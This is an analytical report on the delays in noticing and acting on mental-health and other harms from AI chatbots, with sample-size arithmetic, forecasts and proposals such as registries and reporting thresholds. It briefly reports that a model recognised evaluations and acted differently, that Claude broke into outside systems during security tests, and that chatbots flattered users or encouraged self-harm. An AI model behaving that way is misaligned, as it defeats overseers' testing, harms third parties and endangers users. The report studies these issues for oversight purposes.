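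Researchers need fewer people if they compare average scores on a depression questionnaire instead of counting diagnoses. If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.028 standard deviations in the average raises the share of people above the threshold for depression from 10% to 10.5%. Detecting that shift takes about 20,000 people per group, roughly ten times as many as completed the month of daily chats in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. They estimated that a friendly chatbot had no effect on emotional health compared with a cold one, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way. Their result therefore can't rule out an effect that would mean half a million extra cases.

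### Confounding, and the shortage of non-users

These sample sizes are enough only if researchers randomly assign people to use the product or not. Otherwise, some other difference between users and non-users can make their health differ (confounding).

For example, suppose a fifth of people are lonely, and 20% of lonely people and 7.5% of others are depressed, so the overall rate is 10%. A chatbot has no effect on anyone's mood, but 60% of lonely people use it, compared with 50% of others. Then 10.4% of users and 9.6% of non-users will be depressed. This difference of 0.8 percentage points is not caused by the chatbot, but it is larger than the real effect of half a point in the earlier example, and a bigger sample would not remove it. Researchers can adjust for loneliness if they have measured it, but not for causes they haven't thought of.

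The harm would also be hard to see in national statistics. If half the population used the harmful product, the national depression rate would rise only from 10% to 10.25%, and a recession or a change in how doctors diagnose depression could easily hide that increase.

Comparing users with non-users also becomes harder as a product spreads. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 52% of American adults had used AI chatbots, so there were still many non-users at that point. If use reached 95%, only one person in 20 would be a non-user, and a random sample of the public would need about 610,000 people to match the precision of two groups of 58,000. The remaining non-users would probably be unusual in other ways, and many would also be affected indirectly, through friends and colleagues who use AI.

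Zhao and colleagues expect studies of new users to become harder as the number of non-users shrinks, and suggest trials in which existing users stop. As with social media, a short break would miss effects that persist after people stop, such as lost skills, and it can't show what a teenager who grew up with AI would have learned without it.

### Where the past is a poor guide

The medicines that regulators withdrew stayed chemically the same from launch to withdrawal, but AI models change within months. About 60% of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied in December 2025 were with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Eleven months later, Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos 5.2. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behavior toward users increased steadily over that period.

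Frequent model updates weaken slow studies. If a year-long study covers four versions of a model and only one of them causes harm, the average effect falls to a quarter and the required sample rises sixteenfold, to about 900,000 people per group. The company may also have retired the harmful version by the time the results appear. However, harm from a sudden change can be easier to trace, because if complaints rise in the week of an update, the update is an obvious possible cause.

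Users of the same chatbot also receive different answers. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues wrote 2,160 scenarios from 18 real cases of severe harm, varied the user's age, sex and income, and played them out with four models. The models tended to respond worse to elderly users than to others, and better to people on low and middle incomes than to the rich. Another AI model rated each reply without seeing the earlier conversation, so the exact scores are uncertain. But a product that is safe for the average user could still be dangerous for a particular group, and a study that measured only the average would miss that.

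Tests before release are becoming less trustworthy because some models detect that they are being tested, a problem with no equivalent in medicines. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of its automated behaviour tests of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced what it did. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%.

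cheema complains that Anthropic has offered little or no estimate of how much this suspicion changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If models flatter people less when they detect a test, pre-release tests will look better than ordinary use. Institutions would then depend even more on evidence from real users.

Users may not notice gradual changes in themselves. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, interviewed 18 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support, and had eight of them keep diaries for four weeks. Most had started with practical tasks and drifted into confiding. One said, "I actually don't remember how I got started." Vecchione and colleagues argue that existing safety checks focus on crises and single replies, and so miss dependence that builds over weeks.

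### What conversation records can reveal

Chatbots leave much better records than earlier technologies did, and AI can read them quickly. Sharma and colleagues published their analysis within about six weeks of the last conversation it covered, while the study of Facebook's arrival at American colleges came out more than ten years after the survey it used.

In their method, a small model first discards conversations that are clearly irrelevant, such as most programming questions. A stronger model rates the rest for severity, then writes summaries that leave out private details. Finally, software groups similar summaries so researchers can see common patterns without reading anyone's messages. The stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale more than 95% of the time. That is accurate enough to follow a trend, but estimates of rates as low as one in 5,600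 could be wrong.

The method can't measure what happens to people after they close the chat. This study analyzed conversations one at a time, so it could not show whether anyone grew more dependent over a year. Outsiders can't repeat the study without the company's data.

Complete records don't guarantee that anyone will search them properly. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude had broken into outside computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a fourth incident, from January, which staff discovered in August while preparing files for an outside evaluator. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts from tests and training, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as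 serious.

A company with every transcript on file still took about seven months to find one break-in. The later search shows how much AI can now check, but by then the staff knew exactly what they were looking for. Emergency department records had the same weakness in the vaping outbreak. Flattery and dependence are harder to define than a break-in, and most users never describe their depression or failing skills to a chatbot.

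AI companies could also run trials that universities can't. Two groups of 58,000 would together make up about one in 7,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. If the users consented, a company could give each group a different version of the model and then ask both groups about their health. Faster analysis would not shorten the wait for a harm that takes years to develop.

### A forecast by type of harm

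The earlier cases suggest very different delays for three types of harm. The ranges below assume that the harm is real and comes from an AI product with at least 100 million users. Each confidence level is a judgement about the whole row, not the output of a statistical model.

| Type of harm | First published report | Official response | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctive and acute, such as a rare poisoning caused by a chatbot's advice | Within 18 months of wide use | 1 to 12 months after the report | 80% |
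| Psychiatric, such as delusions or dependence | 3 months to 4 years after wide use | 1 to 4 years after the report | 70% |
| Diffuse, such as weaker judgement or slightly more depression | Within 5 years of wide use | Official scientific review accepts the harm 6 to 20 years after wide use | 60% |

For distinctive harms, an official response means an advisory or anything stronger. The lung injury from vaping drew one in 36 days, and weight-loss drugs that damaged the heart drew one in a median of half a year. Those drugs took 5.5 years to produce a first report of harm, but a popular chatbot reaches far more people in its first months than they did.

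For psychiatric harms, a formal complaint to a regulator also counts as a response. The first report of a chatbot-linked death came four months after ChatGPT's release, and the psychologists' letter to the FTC followed 21 months later. For medicines launched after 1960 and later withdrawn, the first report of harm came a median of four years after launch, and withdrawal took a median of three more. Gaming took far longer, but professional bodies now watch digital products more closely. An official diagnosis will take much longer than a complaint. The WHO took five years to adopt gaming disorder after starting work on it, so there is about an 80% chance that neither the DSM nor the ICD will contain a formal diagnosis specific to chatbot use before 2032.

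Diffuse harms need a stricter test because warnings about them are easy to issue. The American Psychological Association criticised flattering chatbots in November 2025, four months before the experiments in *Science* appeared. A diffuse harm therefore counts as noticed here only when an official scientific review, such as one by the US National Academies, concludes that AI has measurably changed a specific outcome across the population. The estimated range for this is late 2028 to late 2042, counting from ChatGPT's release. The low end allows four years for the data needed for a good study to exist, about as long as it took after Facebook's launch, and two more for a review. The high end reflects the National Academies' conclusion, nearly 20 years after Facebook's launch, that research had still not shown such a change. There is perhaps a 10% chance that a review will accept a real harm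 before this range, and a 30% chance that one will do so later or never.

Several results would prove these forecasts wrong:

- Three of the next five distinctive harms fall outside their ranges. If 80% is the right confidence level, that should happen only about 6% of the time.
- Most new psychiatric harms draw an official response within six months, which would mean that institutions have learned more from social media than the forecast assumes.
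- WHO or the American Psychiatric Association adopts a formal diagnosis of chatbot addiction before 2032.
- An official review accepts a diffuse harm before late 2028, most likely because a company has run a very large trial and published it.

Early tallies leave out the slowest responses. A fair check of the first two rows would therefore list every harm known by 2032 from products released in 2027, including any discovered only in the last year. It would measure each delay from the date the product came into wide use.

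## Ways to shorten the delay

Most proposals for shortening the delay would help institutions notice harms sooner, and several are already in use on a small scale. Fewer would help researchers establish what caused them or make institutions act, even though most of the delay in responding to chatbots came after the first report.

### Registries of unconfirmed harms

Orben and Matias want policymakers or civil society groups to set up registries where anyone can report harm from a digital product, much as people already report polluted waterways. They would also add the role of digital technology to existing records, such as death records, according to the University of Cambridge.

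Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* describes how a registry of suspected harms could set priorities. It would log severe incidents before anyone had confirmed them, and each suspected harm would move up, down or off a public list as evidence came in. Companies could start on a safer design before a regulator required one. Scientists could cite the list when applying for funding, but the registry wouldn't pay for investigations itself, which is its obvious weakness.

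Private groups already collect reports about chatbots. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the Human Line Project had almost 450 stories of delusions from 31 countries by June 2026. The AI Psychological Research Coalition also takes reports from the public, according to Gavin's *AI chatbots spark mental health concerns, including psychosis risk*. The coalition held its first conference in October (SmarterArticles, *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly*, 2026).

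These collections can correct assumptions about how a harm starts, though they can't show how common it is. The Human Line Project's founder estimates that only about 5% of the conversations that ended in delusion began with someone seeking therapy. Illinois, Nevada and Tennessee have banned AI systems designed for mental health treatment, but Mills Rodrigo points out that these laws don't cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT. If the estimate is even roughly right, the bans don't address most of these conversations.

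A registry also needs to record the right details. The standard form in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) has fields for the model's name, version and release date, how the person was using it, and the type of harm. The version is especially useful, though many users won't know it.

### A thousand reports after a news story

The number of reports a registry receives depends on three things:

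reports = users × share harmed × share of those harmed who report it

A news story can multiply the number of reports a registry receives, even if no one else is harmed. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, and a registry receives 50 reports a month of delusions linked to it. A newspaper then describes a striking case, and the registry receives 1,000 reports the next month.

The registry should first sort the reports by when the harm began. If 700 describe harm that began in earlier months or years, the story has mainly prompted people to report old cases. The other 300 are still six times the usual monthly total, but people with recent problems may also have become more willing to report them.

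Comparing versions of the chatbot can help here. Suppose the company had recently given a new version to 4 million users chosen at random, while 6 million kept the old one. If both versions are equally harmful, about 120 of the 300 recent reports should come from users of the new version, and chance alone would rarely move that number below 103 or above 137.

| Explanation | Reports from 4 million users of the new version | Reports from 6 million users of the old version |
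|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 122 (31 per million) | 178 (30 per million) |
| New version is more harmful | 200 (50 per million) | 100 (17 per million) |

The registry has 1,000 reports either way, but only the second result is a signal. The comparison works because the story made both groups more likely to report. It would fail if the newspaper had named the new version, because that version's users would have more reason to report. In that case the registry would need a source that publicity affects less, such as the company's conversation records. Even a clear signal would show only that one version was worse than the other, not how many people either had harmed.

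### Sorting social media posts

People often complain online long before they fill in a complaint form. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), working at Google, used one of the company's language models to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for descriptions of harm from AI. The model selected 575,000 posts, summarised them and grouped the complaints into 12 categories with 47 subcategories, without being given an existing list of harms.

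The researchers checked the selection by reading 50 posts that the model had selected and 50 that it had rejected. Of the selected posts, 35 were about harm from AI, as was one of the rejected posts, so the researchers report that the model found 97% of the relevant posts. That figure is too high because the model rejected about nine times as many posts as it selected. If it was wrong about one in 50 of all the rejected posts, it missed roughly 100,000 relevant posts and found about 80% of them. This estimate is also very uncertain because it depends on a single wrongly rejected post.

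The most impressive result concerns grief over lost AI companions. About 8,500 posts described it, with peaks in August 2025 and February 2026, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. Rowe and colleagues found no direct equivalent in the expert lists of AI harms they reviewed. The method can therefore find a harm that nobody had thought to look for, unlike the 2019 search of emergency records.

The peaks were visible within days of each change, but the researchers analysed them months later. OpenAI had already noticed the August protests and briefly brought the model back. The method may also exaggerate growth. Rowe and colleagues chose the 1,000 Reddit communities with the highest share of posts about AI harm in May and June 2026, then looked back over the previous 16 months. Communities that had only recently started discussing the subject were therefore more likely to be in the sample.

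Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male and American. A more basic problem is that people complain about what they dislike, so a search of complaints will probably miss the effects of flattery, which users enjoy.

### Incident databases and medical records

Two public databases collect reports of AI incidents, mostly from the news: the AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared the first with a much better record, the reports that companies testing self-driving cars in California must file for every collision. There were up to 22 collisions in a month, but the database never had more than four incidents in a month. The two counts were barely correlated (0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match).

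News coverage can also inflate the count. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the OECD monitor for American incidents involving chatbots and self-harm. They found eight records for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The monitor also logged coverage of the Danish study of patient records as an incident, under the title *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (OECD, 2026).

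Mengesha and colleagues recommend estimating harm and exposure separately. They calculate that the number of conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The total harm therefore grew, even though the share of conversations with such responses fell from 60% to about a third.

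This is the right way to frame the question, but Mengesha and colleagues took the share of bad replies from OpenAI's ratings of its own models and assumed that other chatbots were similar. The apparent improvement therefore mostly reflects OpenAI's assessment of its own models.

Hospital records don't depend on journalists in the same way, though headlines can affect what doctors write down. The Danish search found 38 patients whose illness seemed to have worsened because of chatbots, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Østergaard told Healthcare in Europe that part of the increase over time was probably due to greater awareness among staff. A simple remedy is for clinics to ask every patient the same questions, which would make a rise in positive answers much harder to attribute to the news. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*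 suggests asking which models patients use, why and how often, and how that use affects their work and relationships.

### Establishing the cause

Better counts won't show whether heavy chatbot use causes psychosis or results from it. The psychiatrist Karthik Sarma says heavy use could be a symptom of psychosis, cause it in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or worsen it in someone already susceptible. He and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, planned a study with Stanford that would compare patients' chatbot conversations with their medical histories and treatment records (UCSF, 2026).

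Such records could show whether a delusion appeared before or after a chatbot began to endorse it. Mills Rodrigo describes an earlier analysis of almost 400,000 messages from 19 people, in which the users and the chatbots both contributed to the delusions. But all 19 had become delusional, so the messages can't show how many people had similar conversations and stayed well.

For that comparison, researchers need data on ordinary users. In written answers to senators in September 2025, Prinstein asked for independent scientists to have access to anonymised conversations and to the models and their training data. He also suggested that users could let researchers link their conversations to surveys or health records, and he expected the most from this kind of access. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill that the psychologists' association supports, would give researchers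 access to social media data. One of its sponsors was preparing a similar bill for AI.

Linked records have drawbacks. People who agree to share intimate conversations may differ from those who refuse. Someone could also recognise participants from the details, even without their names. Companies can also give researchers incomplete data, as Meta did.

Studies also need to follow people through model updates. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that the risk usually builds over days or weeks. Model versions also differ a great deal. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, cites a child-safety test on emotional grooming and manipulation, where higher scores are safer. GPT-4o scored 8%, GPT-5.2 scored 90% and GPT-5.4 fell back to 77%. A study that recorded only that people used ChatGPT would average these versions together.

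Companies could make it easier to run trials of different versions of a model by releasing each update to randomly chosen users a few months before everyone else. Such a trial would expose people only to models that the company planned to release anyway. But a few months is too short to detect harms that take years to develop.

### Acting on less proof

Orben and Matias's main proposal for faster action is "minimum viable evidence". The University of Cambridge explains that scientists and designers now often need causal proof of harm before they can test a remedy. Under this proposal, testing would start earlier and run alongside the research on causes. Panels of affected people, members of the public or experts (in rapid "science courts") would decide how much evidence was enough. The panels would require less if a company obstructed independent research and was not open about its own safety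 tests.

For example, a panel might normally want two good studies before testing a night-time limit on a companion app. If the app's maker refused to share data, a well-documented set of complaints might be enough. A short trial has few downsides and is easy to stop, so it is reasonable even when harm is fairly unlikely. The rule would also remove a company's incentive to keep the evidence weak.

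However, a company's secrecy is not evidence that its product is harmful, and some companies have real privacy reasons for withholding conversations. The rule is therefore easier to defend for temporary trials than for permanent bans. Panels might also disagree. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) note in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* that scientific organisations have already reached different conclusions and recommendations on social media and adolescents' mental health.

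Politicians may skip the testing. State legislators introduced nearly 100 bills about chatbots in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, objects that many of these bills copy ineffective social media rules, such as age checks and blanket bans, and recommends targeted safeguards against documented harms. But new laws can serve as tests. Eric Lin, a Stanford psychiatrist who testified for Washington State's law requiring chatbots to disclose that they are AI, told Mills Rodrigo that the law offers a chance to learn whether such measures work. Researchers could compare Washington with states that have no such law if someone collects the same health data in both.

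### Thresholds, provisional names and a new agency

Institutions could also decide in advance what evidence would trigger which response. European officials already do this with their fixed limit on bacteria in consumer products. Abraham and colleagues propose a similar scheme for AI, with closer monitoring while incidents are rare and stronger measures, such as mandatory reporting and audits, once incidents grow faster than AI use. They want experts to decide when a harm has entered a new phase. Their automatic classification of the self-driving car incidents from news reports matched the official collision record in only 15% of months, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

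The reporting thresholds now in law are very high. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the act defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also covers some smaller incidents, such as an injury after a developer loses control of a model. The act probably wouldn't cover a teenager's suicide after months of conversation with a model. California has had a similar law since January 2026, and Illinois will follow in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

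New York will also exempt the reports from its public records law. Similar secrecy helped keep deaths in Fisher-Price's infant sleeper out of public view for years. The European Union's AI Act requires broader reporting, but companies will report to different authorities, and nobody has to combine or publish the reports (Mengesha and colleagues).

A provisional diagnosis would help researchers count cases the same way, as the DSM's provisional listing did for gaming. But it could take years, so a working case definition, like CDC's for the vaping lung injury, would be a better first step. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* provides a possible basis for one. The Vanderbilt team's raters sorted cases by whether the chatbot was a catalyst, amplifier, co-author or object of the delusion. Other hospitals would need to check that their clinicians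 could apply these categories consistently.

The most ambitious proposal is Hilbert's for a specialised agency, modelled partly on the FDA, that could require approval before high-risk AI systems are released. Hilbert argues that American courts already have the legal principles to hold AI companies responsible, but that lawsuits take years. Government testing institutes can examine models but can't order a recall, and existing regulators each cover only part of the field. Under the proposal, the law would also presume that a system was defective if it caused a foreseeable kind of harm, unless the company showed otherwise. A shared fund could also pay victims without waiting for proof. The American vaccine injury fund makes about 60% of its awards through settlements in which the government doesn't find that a vaccine caused the injury.

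Hilbert has testified as an expert in lawsuits over social media and AI. His strongest historical example is airport screening, which the United States made compulsory in 1973 and which cut hijackings from dozens a year to almost none. But hijackings are obvious, and their cause is not in dispute. Having an agency does not guarantee a fast response to less obvious harms. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, for example, had authority over the infant sleeper the whole time it was on sale.

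### Faster reports and slow decisions

The main reason to doubt that better detection would be enough comes from medicines. Drugs whose side effects were published sooner after launch did not leave the market any sooner after publication. The response to chatbots also shows that better detection may save little time. The psychologists' letter to the FTC came 25 months after ChatGPT's release. Perfect detection would have saved at most four of those months, while halving the action delay would have saved more than ten.

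Deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) are another warning. After adjusting for publicity and the spread of the software, Abraham and colleagues found that the risk rose in March 2022, about a year before the raw number of incidents surged, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of their data. Risk had fallen after TikTok introduced its own policy in 2020, but later government agreements had no such effect. The researchers measured the software's spread crudely, by its popularity on the code-sharing site GitHub, but their explanation that nobody can recall software anonymous users have already copied is plausible. Regulators have a better chance with the most popular chatbots, because a few companies control them.

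| Proposal | Stage it would speed up | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public registries | Noticing | Private groups collect reports |
| Sorting social media posts | Noticing | Tested on past posts |
| Incident databases | Noticing | In use, but mostly based on news stories |
| Searches of medical records | Noticing, with some evidence on cause | Separate studies in Denmark and Tennessee |
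| Access to company data | Establishing cause | Proposed in Congress; some users donate their conversations |
| Minimum viable evidence | Acting | Proposal only |
| Thresholds agreed in advance | Noticing and acting | In law for the gravest incidents, but they trigger a report rather than a remedy |
| Provisional diagnosis | Establishing cause, and some treatment | Exists for gaming, not for chatbots |
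| Dedicated agency | Acting | Proposal only, though a New York state office will receive incident reports |

The most practical way to notice harms and act on them sooner is to set thresholds that trigger a review, because existing regulators and associations could do this without waiting for a new agency. For example, the psychologists' association could commit to reviewing the evidence within 90 days whenever two hospital systems report the same new problem.

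A threshold doesn't help when nobody can measure the harm. If a technology slightly raised rates of depression, most of the delay would come from establishing the cause, and complaints would reveal almost nothing. Of these proposals, staged releases combined with linked health records are the most promising for such harms, but they depend on the companies' cooperation or a law that requires it.
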